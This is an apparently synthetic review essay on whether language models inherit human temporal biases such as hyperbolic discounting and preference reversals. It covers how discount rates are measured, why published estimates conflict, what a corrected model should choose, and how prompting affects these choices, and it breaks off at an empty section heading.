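# Correcting inherited temporal biases in language models

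## Temporal bias and how it is measured in language models

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. People make such a choice when they spend a bonus instead of paying it into a pension, or when they put off an operation. Economists and psychologists mostly study choices between a smaller-sooner reward, such as 100 dollars today, and a larger-later one, such as 110 dollars in ten days. Almost everyone wants something extra for waiting. Researchers call this a bias only when people demand so much that they give up good returns, or when the amount they demand depends on how near the earlier payment is, so that they plan to wait and then don't.

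Language models learn from human writing and then from human judgements of their answers, so they may have picked up human habits of choice. This matters more now that people consult them about loans and savings and let them act as agents. Several research groups have therefore asked models the questions that psychologists ask people. The groups disagree even on whether models are more or less impatient than humans, which makes it hard to know what correction to apply.

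### Discount functions and preference reversals

A discount function turns an amount $A$ that arrives after a delay $D$ into a present value $V$. The textbook version is exponential discounting:

$$V = A\,\delta^{D}$$

Here the discount factor $\delta$ is a number slightly below 1, and value falls by the same proportion in every equal period of delay. The discount rate is the speed of that fall. Experiments with people usually fit better with hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply at first and then slowly:

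$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a discount rate of $k = 0.013$ a day for a human control group. At that rate, 110 dollars in ten days is worth 110/1.13, or 97.3 dollars, today, so a person choosing between that and 100 dollars now takes the 100. If both payments are delayed by a year, the 100 dollars due in 365 days is worth 17.4 dollars today and the 110 due in 375 days is worth 18.7, so the same person prefers to wait for the 110. This change is called a preference reversal. As the year passes, the person continues to prefer the 110 dollars until the first payment is about 23 days away, and then prefers the 100 again.

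Economists call the two properties that fail here stationarity and time consistency. Stationarity means that a choice made today between two options stays the same if both are delayed by the same amount of time. Time consistency means that a plan made today is still preferred when the time comes to carry it out.

An exponential chooser cannot reverse in this way. The value of the 110 dollars relative to the 100 is $1.1\,\delta^{10}$ whatever the starting date, because the extra year multiplies both values by the same factor. She may still be very impatient. If value falls by more than about 0.95% for each day of delay, she takes the 100 dollars in both versions of the choice. So a high discount rate is not by itself evidence of present bias, and correcting one does not necessarily affect the other.

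A common way to write present bias down is the beta-delta formula, which Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, take from the economist David Laibson:

$$U = u_0 + \beta(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots)$$

The $u$ terms are the benefits in each period, $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor, and $\beta$ reduces all later benefits by the same proportion, however long the delay. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9 and $\delta$ is so close to 1 that it can be ignored over these delays. Then 110 dollars in ten days is worth 99, less than 100 dollars now. If the choice is made a year ahead, $\beta$ applies to both payments, and the larger one is worth 99 against 90. The hyperbolic chooser changed her mind about three weeks before the first payment, while this one changes it only when that payment becomes immediate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*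 (2025), an econometrics paper, treats such reversals as the defining feature of present bias, though whether every reversal is a mistake is a separate question.

### Inferring a discount rate from choices

Researchers infer a model's discount rate from the choices it makes, because the model's own statement of the rate would be weak evidence and could just be repeated from a textbook. The set of questions they use is called the elicitation task, and these tasks differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

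The simplest method is a choice list. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models eight rows, each offering a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that starts at 20 cents and shrinks down the list. The model names the first row at which it prefers to wait. If it switches as soon as the earlier sum reaches 19 cents, its discount factor over the three-week gap is about 19/20, or 0.95. The least patient answer on the list gives 0.62. Neither payment is immediate, so the present-bias parameter $\beta$ applies to both and cancels out. The list therefore measures patience over three weeks but cannot detect present bias.

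Psychologists often use the Kirby questionnaire, 27 choices between a sum today and a larger one some days or months later. Every item has a break-even rate, the $k$ at which the two options are worth the same:

$$k = \frac{\text{larger}/\text{smaller} - 1}{\text{delay}}$$

This comes to about 0.25 a day for 31 dollars today against 85 in a week, and 0.01 for the example of 100 against 110 dollars in ten days. Someone who waits for the 85 but not for the 110 must have a $k$ between 0.01 and 0.25, and the other items narrow the range. The scorer picks the rate that agrees with the most answers and reports the percentage that agree as a measure of consistency.

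In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how language models discount future money over a range of delays. The models chose between 1000 dollars now and a multiple of that amount, from 0.5 to 30 times, after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers fitted a logistic function, an S-shaped curve for the probability of waiting as the multiple grows. The indifference multiplier is the multiple at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. If it is 2 at twelve months, a dollar in a year is worth half a dollar now. The reciprocals of the multipliers form a discount curve, and the researchers checked whether an exponential or a hyperbolic formula fit it better.

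Erdem and Ashok replaced the repeated choices with direct questions about what amount $X$ in one year and what amount $Y$ in ten years would be as good as 100 dollars today. The two answers are enough to solve for both parameters.

$$\delta = \left(\frac{X}{Y}\right)^{1/9}, \qquad \beta = \frac{100}{\delta X}$$

The median answers in their pooled data on 53 countries and seven models, 200 and 1000 dollars, give a $\delta$ of 0.84 a year and a $\beta$ of 0.60. This method needs only two answers, but a small change in either one moves both parameters. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions* describes a related problem in human data, where the estimate of the product of $\beta$ and $\delta$ can be quite precise while each parameter remains uncertain.

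With open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, there is a more direct reading. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, worked on risk, not time, but the method carries over to any forced choice between a label A and a label B. Before it emits a word or word fragment (a token), a model computes a score for every token it knows. These scores are the logits, and the probability of A relative to B depends only on the gap between them:

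$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

The constant $\tau$, or temperature, sets how much randomness the software adds, so the researcher can see the strength of a preference as well as its direction without sampling the same question repeatedly. Buchanan and Foster found that changing an option's position in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, though the rankings mostly stayed the same. If an elicitation task always lists the immediate reward first, researchers may mistake some of this position effect for impatience.

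None of these procedures observes a reversal. A fitted curve implies one only if the model would apply the same curve when both dates lie in the future. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for a reversal directly. The model rates its preference on a seven-point scale, first between a smaller immediate reward and a larger later one, then between the same rewards with both dates pushed far into the future. The result counts as hyperbolic discounting only if the model leans toward the smaller reward in the near version and the larger reward in the distant one.

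### What the measurements found

The earliest estimates make models look very impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) inferred yearly discount rates from the choices of OpenAI's GPT in different languages. The rates were about 170 to 195% in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and 195 to 220% in languages that mark it strongly. At those rates, $100 due in a year is worth between $31 and $37 today.

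*LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) also found impatience. The researchers asked nine models to choose between 1000 dollars after a delay of one month to 50 years and a sum between 0 and 1000 dollars now, repeating each question 100 times. Six models failed a preliminary check that they understood the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models preferred zero dollars now to a positive sum later, and the smallest Llama 2 and Mistral 7B gave values that did not fall steadily with delay. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than the human subjects of a 1991 experiment by Rachlin and colleagues. A hyperbolic curve fit GPT-4's choices almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.99) but Gemini's poorly (0.57), so the single discount rate for Gemini describes its choices only loosely. Developers have since replaced all of these models,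 so the 2023 and 2024 figures may not describe current assistants.

A year later, Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's discount curve was hyperbolic and that an exponential fitted it poorly. Across their models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit worsened. They excluded models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the trend is shown only for models that have one. It also concerns the curve's shape rather than its steepness, so it does not show whether GPT-4o is more patient than a person. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the hyperbolic shape as a sign that large models care about the long run, because the curve flattens at long delays. That is a fair reading of the curve at long delays, but the curve is also steep near the present, and every choice they tested included 1000 dollars now as an option. The result is therefore equally compatible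 with a model that would reverse its plans.

Erdem and Ashok, also in 2025, found the opposite of present bias. Their seven models, among them GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1, had higher values of both $\beta$ and $\delta$ than almost all of the 53 countries. The models' median answers were 105 dollars for one year and 259 for ten, which gives a $\delta$ of 0.90 and a $\beta$ of 1.05, or a slight premium on the future. Some of this is hard to interpret, because Erdem and Ashok report a $\delta$ above 1 for four models, which would mean that a sum is worth more the later it arrives. But in their table, every model's median is at most 110 dollars for one year and at least 150 for ten, which puts $\delta$ below 1 for all of them. The anomaly may be in $\beta$ instead. Either way, the parameters fit a model that answers with something like a bank's interest rate.

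*EconEvals* (2025) found that models' choices tended to imply a higher annual interest rate for a one-month delay than for longer delays. Present bias would produce this pattern, but so would a fixed cost of waiting. A fixed cost of two dollars on a payment of 100 dollars would imply a rate of about 27% a year for a one-month wait, but 2% for a one-year wait. The effect was not large. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the least patient model at one month, chose 100 dollars now over 105 dollars in a month in only one of 20 trials.

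In 2026 Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Kirby questionnaire to two small Qwen3 models from Alibaba and to versions of Gemini and Claude. They report that the models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than the human rate of 0.013. The threefold figure comes from a Qwen model told to answer as a heroin user. Without such a persona, the rates were 0.0016 to 0.0025, roughly five to eight times lower than the human rate.

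### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the answer is that estimates of human discount rates vary widely. *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies with Wealth in the Utility Function* (2019), a macroeconomics paper, reports a median rate of 35% a year across 43 older studies of people and 43% across 16 newer ones that allow for present bias, with a very wide spread. The Kirby control group is far more impatient than either median. The conversions below put the estimates on one scale, using simple arithmetic from the published rates and answers.

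| Whose choices | Source | Value today of 100 dollars due in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People, median of 43 studies | *Resolving New Keynesian Anomalies* | 74 |
| People, median of 53 countries | Erdem and Ashok | 50 or less |
| People, Kirby control group | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 17 |
| Seven models, matching sums, 2025 | Erdem and Ashok | 95 |
| Qwen3, Gemini and Claude, Kirby questionnaire, 2026 | Rios-Sialer and colleagues | 52 to 63 |
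| GPT, repeated choices, 2023 | *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* | 31 to 37 |

The 2026 models look patient compared with the Kirby controls but impatient compared with the median of 43 studies. The comparison extrapolates the Kirby rates somewhat, since the questionnaire's longest delays are about half a year. Even so, human valuations of 17 dollars in one row and 74 in another are a poor baseline for judging whether a model is biased.

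The size of the reward also matters. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, a pattern known as the magnitude effect, which Mazyaki and colleagues mention. Kirby's items involve less than 100 dollars, while Ross and colleagues used 1000. If a model's discount rate did not depend on the size of the sum, the model would look more patient than humans on the Kirby items and less patient at 1000 dollars. This could explain some of the conflict, but it is conjecture because the two groups tested different models.

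Then there is the method itself, and here the evidence comes from within one paper. Besides the standard scoring, Rios-Sialer and colleagues took each Kirby item and varied the later reward, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model's answer flipped. On the ordinary questionnaire Qwen3-4B had a rate of 0.0025, well below the human controls. By the flip-point method its median rate was 0.018, which is above them. Qwen3-8B went from 0.0016 to 0.057, though it flipped on only eight of the 27 items, so that median rests on very little. The same weights, asked about the same delays, are either several times more patient than people or less patient. (Asking the models to reason aloud moved the results again.)

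One possible explanation is that many models have no stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and premium across pairs of smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards and fitted the probability of waiting. That probability should rise with the premium and fall with the delay, but for most models, including several that reason before they answer, the fitted surface did not have this shape. A program will still return a best-fitting $k$ for such data, even though the data lack the pattern that $k$ is meant to summarise.

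Rewording a question can also change a model's answers. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models how much money a user should accept for a one-hour delay to an appointment. This measures the value of waiting time rather than discounting, but the researchers found the switch point with the same logistic method, using 49 offers between 1 and 25 dollars. Under two wordings, Mistral-Large-3 gave continental averages between 9 and 18 dollars. Under a third, it gave the maximum of 25 dollars for all 193 countries. The answers of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro varied much less across wordings. Mazyaki and colleagues (2025) found that answers can vary even without rewording. GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model gave varying answers to an identical question, while Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial regardless of context.

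To show that a technique has reduced a model's discount rate, researchers need a baseline measured over several wordings of the question, with the options in both orders. Otherwise, the shift might be no larger than what a paraphrase produces.

### How a model could inherit the bias

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. Text written by people often expresses impatience, and it also includes proverbs and research papers about impatience. A model that predicts text well will reproduce all three. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview took the 100 dollars in the EconEvals trial, its explanation cited liquidity, risk and "a bird in the hand". Ross and colleagues started from the idea that training text might carry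 human biases into models. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of large models grow more alike and suggest overlapping pretraining data as the reason, though their finding is about preferences in general rather than about time. Models could also give human-looking answers from memory. Ross and colleagues concede that their models may have memorised the original experiments, in which case a hyperbolic curve would show that the models had learned the research on such curves.

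After pretraining comes fine-tuning, which is further training of the same weights towards a more specific objective. Buchanan and Foster used it to write chosen levels of risk tolerance into an open model, whose choices then matched the targets closely. That is evidence about risk, but it does show that training can install an economic preference. Developers of assistants rely heavily on one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score $r$, usually on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

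$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Mazeika and colleagues insist on distinguishing the reward model, which is a training tool, from the assistant's own preferences.

Human ratings could pass on a bias in two ways. If raters are impatient, they may prefer answers that recommend the quick payoff, and the reward model will learn to score such answers highly. Raters also judge an answer when they read it, before anyone knows how the advice will turn out, so they can reward its immediate appeal and overlook later harm. This second tendency, rater myopia, can occur even when the question isn't about time or money. There is little direct evidence that either tendency shapes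 models' discounting. Erdem and Ashok noticed that the models' answers to their 14 financial questions most resembled those of respondents in Tanzania, and they speculate that raters in East Africa influenced the models. But eight of those questions concern risk and only three concern time, and a resemblance to one country out of 53 has many possible causes.

The measurements do not prove the hypothesis that language models inherit temporal biases from people. They record how finished models choose, but do not separate the effects of the training text, the human ratings used in training, and the wording of the question. If models simply copied human impatience, we would expect their discount rates to be close to human rates, but some estimates are higher and others lower. A better test would give the same choices to one model before and after its training on human ratings and compare the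 discount curves.

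## What a corrected model should choose

Because impatience and preference reversals are separate faults, a correction needs a target for each.

A model that halves the value of money for every month of delay is an exponential discounter, so its preferences never reverse as the payment dates get closer. But it would take 100 dollars now over 190 in a month, giving up a 90% return. A model that always picks the later payment is just as consistent, but it would wait ten years to get 101 dollars instead of 100.

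Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested models on choices where patience alone was no help. Their prompts offered 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum (100,000 to 500,000) in ten years, and some also set a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option in about half of these cases. Its choices depended mostly on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the reward. On the Kirby questionnaire, the same model had looked about five times more patient than people. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family chose the payment that would arrive in time at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

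### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The usual test for a reversal does not quite measure consistency. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tracks both the day on which someone chooses and the day on which the money arrives, and so distinguishes three properties.

| Property | The choice stays the same when |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | the payments move later but the day of choosing does not |
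| Time invariance | the payments and the day of choosing move later together |
| Time consistency | the day of choosing moves later but the payments do not |

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, someone whose choices are stationary and time invariant is also time consistent. If the payments and the day of choosing both move four weeks later, the choice stays the same by time invariance. If only the payments then move back to their original dates, the choice stays the same by stationarity. The person therefore makes the same choice between the original payments when choosing four weeks later, as time consistency requires.

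If one session includes a question about today and next week and another about two later dates, both choices are made on the same day, so the answers can test only stationarity. Researchers who infer time inconsistency from them are assuming time invariance, usually without saying so.

Halevy checked that assumption with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between 100 dollars and various sums, from 99 to 110 dollars, paid a week later, and the experimenters noted the sum at which the student switched to waiting. Students made these choices twice on the same day, once with the 100 dollars paid immediately and once with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later, the experimenters repeated the second set of choices, in which the 100 dollars was now immediate.

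Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 were time consistent. But 15 of those 56 had violated stationarity, and 25 of the 61 inconsistent students had satisfied it. Judging consistency from a single session would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117. Only three students fitted the textbook picture of present bias, in which a person is less patient about the immediate pair, and in the same way on both days. The exact counts depend on treating a one-dollar difference as real, but ignoring differences of up to a dollar only lowers the 40 to 38.

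If a language model has no memory, and the question says "today" and "in a week" without a calendar date, then asking it again in four weeks means sending exactly the same text. Time invariance then holds automatically, apart from random variation in the answers, unless the developer has changed the model. In that special case, a failure of stationarity does imply time inconsistency, so one session is enough to detect it.

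The shortcut fails once a model works as an agent that keeps notes and knows the date. A proper test would have the agent choose between two future payments, keep its record until the day the first payment is due, and then choose again. The tester would have to run the second choice both with and without showing the agent its first answer. Halevy withheld the students' first answers because people may repeat themselves just to look consistent, and a model may copy an answer from its own notes.

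A change of choice is inconsistent only if nothing relevant has changed in the meantime. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, define consistency relative to circumstances, so a person who planned to exercise and then twists an ankle can drop the plan without being inconsistent. By this standard, the seven-point test from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which compares a near pair of rewards with a distant pair, tests stationarity.

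### What a reversal costs

The main argument for correcting reversals is that other people can profit from them. Take the present-biased chooser from the previous section, who cuts the value of every delayed payment by 10% ($\beta = 0.9$) and otherwise hardly discounts. She is due 100 dollars in a year. For a fee of 50 cents, a trader offers to replace that payment with 110 dollars ten days later. She values the two payments at 90 and 99 dollars, so she accepts. When the year is up, the trader offers her 100 dollars immediately in exchange for the 110, for another 50 cents. Waiting is now worth 99 dollars to her and the swap is worth 99.50 after the fee, so she accepts again. She ends up with her original 100 dollars on the original date, but has paid a dollar in fees. Economists call such a sequence a money pump or Dutch book.

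She loses the dollar only because she doesn't anticipate the second trade. *Sophisticated present bias*, a teaching text on behavioural economics, illustrates this with a library fine of 10 dollars today, 15 next week or 25 the week after. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, paying next week feels like losing 7.50, so a naive borrower puts it off. A week later the 15 is due immediately and the 25 feels like 12.50, so he puts it off again and ends up paying 25. A borrower with the same $\beta$ who predicts his own behaviour pays the 10 at once. But foresight doesn't always help. In another of the text's examples, an agent who knows he won't hold out for a great film settles for a mediocre one today, while a naive agent waits a week and sees a better one.

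Markets also limit the damage. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns, even if her preferences are inconsistent, because rival traders compete the profit away. A monopolist could still exploit her. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2020) show that a naive customer's loss shrinks towards zero as the contract gets longer, although customers still save too little if the firm doesn't know how present-biased they are.

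These results are theorems about idealised markets. Ericson and Laibson describe less reassuring theoretical work on contracts, in which firms load fees onto the end of gym memberships because customers overestimate how promptly they will cancel. A model that negotiates for its user might be in a worse position than the gym member, since anyone with access to the same model could find its switching points in advance by querying it. This is conjecture, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the market results.

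The argument also doesn't establish how patient a model should be. A model that halves the value of money for each month of delay can't be money-pumped, but it will always sell a claim to 190 dollars next month for 100 dollars today, because it values that claim at only 95 dollars.

### When hyperbolic choice is reasonable

Some hyperbolic choosers are not making a mistake at all. A promised payment may never arrive, and Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, starts from that risk. If the chance of losing the reward is known and the same every day, its expected value falls exponentially with delay. Usually, however, nobody knows the daily risk, which is called the hazard rate and written $\lambda$. Suppose the chooser's uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with mean $k$, so that small risks are the most likely and large ones are possible.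 The probability that the reward survives a delay $D$ is then the average of the exponential curves for all possible hazard rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the general form of this average, which for the exponential distribution gives

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda D}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kD}$$

This is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The curve flattens because a reward that has survived a long time was probably safe to begin with. At the Kirby control group's rate of 0.013 a day, the reward has a 17% chance of lasting a year. If the hazard were known to be 0.013 a day, the chance would be under 1%.

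So a person who only wants the highest expected payment can take 100 dollars now over 110 in ten days, and still prefer the 110 when both are a year away. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that she should not change her mind when the year is up. By then she has seen the promise hold for 365 days, and her estimate of the mean hazard has fallen from 0.013 to about 0.0023 a day. At that rate the 110 dollars is worth 107.6, so she waits as planned. On this arithmetic she values the two payments relative to each other exactly as she did a year earlier, but Dasgupta and Maskin argue that she should become more determined to wait. In Halevy's terms she violates stationarity and time invariance but is time consistent. The trader with the 50-cent fees collects only one fee from her, for a swap she still thinks worthwhile.

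Dasgupta and Maskin offer an account that does justify changing one's mind. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either crop might ripen early. At first the chance of early blackberries makes them the better bet. That chance shrinks as the days pass and they stay unripe, and at some point the bird does better by switching to the raspberries. It would gain nothing by committing in advance. The same instinct misleads an animal when the dates are fixed, as they are in the laboratory. Some pigeons in such experiments eventually learned to peck a key that removed their option to switch.

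Both accounts depend on uncertainty, so neither justifies a reversal when the prompt guarantees the payment and its date. Even without a guarantee, few payers are as unreliable as a mean risk of 1.3% a day implies. When the prompt leaves the risk open, a researcher can ask the model how likely each payment is to arrive. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* similarly separates people's doubt that a reward will come from their dislike of waiting. If the probabilities the model gives account for its discounting, it is being cautious about risk, and training it to be more patient would make its advice worse.

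A hyperbolic pattern in one session is therefore not enough to justify calling the choices errors. For this reason, Ericson and Laibson write "present-focused" instead of "present-biased", and they note that exponential discounting is sufficient but not necessary for consistent preferences. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. A change of mind is stronger evidence of error when no new information or need explains it.

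### Whose discount rate

Discounting consistently doesn't determine which discount rate to use. For money, there is a good case for using the market interest rate, an argument Ericson and Laibson trace to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928. Someone offered 100 dollars today or 110 in ten days might be able to borrow at 30% a year, more than almost any credit card charged when they wrote. She can choose the 110 dollars, borrow 100 today, and repay about 100.82 in ten days. This gives her 100 dollars now and about 9 more later, so taking the smaller sum is a mistake however impatient she is.

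Most people pay more to borrow than they earn on savings, so the market gives a range instead of a single rate. If waiting pays more than the user's borrowing rate, she should wait, and if it pays less than her savings rate, she should take the money now. In between, the answer depends on her preferences. By this standard, it is sensible to want 105 dollars in a year in place of 100 today, as Erdem and Ashok's models did, and odd to want 200, the human median. But the range is very wide for someone who cannot borrow. Among Halevy's students, 25 took every immediate payment on at least one list, and he suspects that many of them were short of cash. A model that told them all to wait would have given some of them bad advice.

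The market rate is also no guide for goods that people can't easily trade across time, such as health or effort. For these goods, the user's considered preference seems the natural target, but a present-biased user has more than one such preference. In an experiment that Ericson and Laibson describe, 26% of participants who had recently eaten chose an unhealthy snack for the following week, and 70% chose one when the day came. Economists often side with the earlier choice, which means keeping the person's long-run discount factor and setting $\beta$ to 1. The alternative is to treat the person at each date as a separate individual and call a change an improvement only if it leaves none of them worse off. Under that rule, a model that talks the user out of eating chocolate today has not clearly helped, because it leaves today's self worse off.

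A social rate is meant to serve many people at once, but Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that if people differ at all in their patience, every efficient way of combining their preferences is time inconsistent unless one person dictates the outcome. Adding up their utilities produces present bias, through the same averaging that produced Sozou's hyperbola. Take two exponential discounters with yearly factors of 0.9 and 0.5. The average weight they give a reward falls by 30% over the first year of delay, but only by about 10% between the tenth and eleventh, because by then the impatient one gives it almost no weight. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that the group can be time consistent if it gives up time invariance, for instance by sticking to the weights it set at the start. A language model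 fitted to pooled data could therefore come out present-biased if it learns the average of many people, even if each of them is consistent.

The right target also depends on the model's task. A model giving advice needs the user's borrowing costs and deadline, and it can explain a reversal without overruling it. Mazyaki and colleagues want assistants to fit their users' differing long-term goals, but even the reasoning models in their tests adjusted only partly to the identity or location they were given. When a researcher uses a model to simulate survey respondents, the model should reproduce human-like reversals, because removing them would make the simulation less accurate.

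Mazyaki and colleagues found that the models which handled time orientation well also favored the future when they answered as AI decision makers. It is hard to say whether that preference is right, because a model asked if it wants 100 dollars today has no expenses or savings. An agent that manages someone else's money is easier to judge. Its discount rate and deadlines should come from the person who owns the money, and if it sets funds aside in March for a tax bill in June, it should not spend them in May unless something has changed.

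## Prompting a model to reason normatively about time

The easiest way to correct a model's choices is to add an instruction to the prompt. This needs no training data and works even on closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot change. Because the weights stay the same, any correction lasts only as long as the instruction is in the model's context.

To reason normatively is to choose according to what one ought to prefer, rather than to predict what people do prefer. Researchers have tried several ways of getting models to do this. They can give the model a role, such as a rational investor, or tell it to be future-oriented. They can also spell out a decision procedure, describe the mistakes people make and warn the model against them, or ask for chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

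Telling a model to be future-oriented affects its patience. If the model then always waits, its preference reversals disappear too, but only because it never takes the earlier payment. Instructing it to apply one constant discount rate to every payment could remove reversals directly. A model told to act as a rational investor has to work out for itself what such an investor would do, and a model warned about a mistake has to work out how to avoid it. Chain-of-thought prompting lets the model calculate but gives it no standard for choosing, and the model may use its reasoning to justify taking the money now.

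### A rational-investor role

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen questions from psychology to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and each answered every question 100 times. Ten questions test beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and six test preferences. Only one of the six is about time. It asks the model to choose between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow and then, in the same prompt, between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 in 31 days. People typically take the 100 dollars today but wait for the 110 in the distant pair, so the question tests stationarity.

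When the prompt assigned no role, the four largest models split on the question. GPT-4 gave the rational pattern in all 100 runs, Llama 3 70B in seven, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro in none. All the other answers followed the human pattern. Claude and Gemini were surprisingly impatient. A hyperbolic chooser takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow only if $k$ is above 0.1 a day, nearly eight times the rate of the Kirby control group. For a beta-delta chooser, a $\beta$ just below 0.91 is enough, so present bias could explain the result. But the question comes from a 2002 review article on discounting, and the two models may have reproduced the answer that the literature attributes to people.

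With a one-sentence role prompt, Bini and colleagues asked each model to "think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility. The prompt raised the share of rational answers by an average of 4.3 percentage points across the twelve models and six preference questions. On the belief questions, the gain was 3.3 points and only marginally significant. They call the improvement economically modest. For comparison, the newer large models in their sample gave rational answers to the preference questions 23 points less often than the older ones. The 4.3-point gain is also less certain than the significance test implies, because the margins of error treat each question as one unit, and six units are few for that method.

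Bini and colleagues do not separately report the role's effect on the discounting question, but their other results narrow it down a little. Three of the six preference questions concern gains, losses and odds, and the share of rational answers to these together rose by about 4 points. The share for the other three, which concern discounting, bets with unknown odds, and driving across town to save five dollars, must therefore have risen by about 5 points on average. If the discounting question accounted for all of that gain, its share rose by some 15 points. But its share may not have changed, or it may have fallen while the other two rose.

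This particular sentence also seems unlikely to help much, because expected utility is a standard for choices under risk. It requires weighting each outcome by its probability, but it doesn't fix a discount rate or require the rate to be constant. A model that followed the sentence exactly would have no guidance on choosing between an outcome today and one tomorrow. If the role helps with time at all, it is probably because the word "investor" may lead the model to consider interest rates.

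The experiment also tested the opposite role, using a similar sentence that asked the model to answer as a real-world retail investor. This lowered rational answers to the preference questions by 3.9 points, almost the same amount as the other sentence raised them. We would expect this if the models were playing whichever part the prompt assigned.

Bini and colleagues instead suggest that the role makes models think more analytically. Each answer had to include a confidence score and a label, A for intuition or B for analysis. The rational-investor role raised the share of B labels by 11 percentage points, and answers labeled B were 40 percentage points more likely to be rational. After controlling for the label and the confidence score, almost none of the role's own effect remains. But the required format put the choice first and the label last, so the models had already committed to an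 answer when they wrote the label. The label may therefore describe the kind of answer they gave and reveal little about how they arrived at it.

### Procedures and warnings

Adding more detail to the rational-investor sentence did not help. In one version, Bini and colleagues followed it with instructions to list the possible levels of wealth after each action, assign each a utility, weight the utilities by their probabilities and add them up. The share of rational answers was about 10 points lower than with the role alone, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

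In another version, they added a summary of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people misjudge gains, losses and odds. GPT-4o wrote the summary, which ended with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. Another possibility is that the summary gave the models the human answers. One test question checks whether the model avoids risk when it can win money and seeks risk when it can lose some, a pattern the summary describes in people. A model that relies on the prompt might repeat this pattern despite the closing instruction.

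Bini and colleagues tested both versions only on the three questions about risk, so the results don't show whether a warning about present bias would help or backfire, but the prospect-theory result is a reason for caution. Descriptions of hyperbolic discounting often illustrate it with the same choice that Bini and colleagues used as a test, so such a warning could easily contain the human answer to the question that follows. Extra information also caused problems elsewhere in their experiments, where telling the large models the formula behind a series of numbers made their forecasts more biased.

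The four steps would not have helped with time, because none of them mentions a date. In a procedure for time, the model would first discard any payment that arrives after the user's deadline. It would then calculate what the earlier payment would be worth on the date of the later one, using the rate at which the user can borrow or save, and compare the two. For someone who can borrow at 30% a year, 100 dollars today corresponds to about 100.08 tomorrow, so 110 tomorrow is clearly better. The calculation for days 30 and 31 is identical, so the procedure gives the same answer for both pairs and shows why. It would not automatically favour waiting, since it ranks 100 dollars today above 100 tomorrow. Bini and colleagues tested nothing like this, so how well models would follow it is unknown.

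### Telling the model to favour the future

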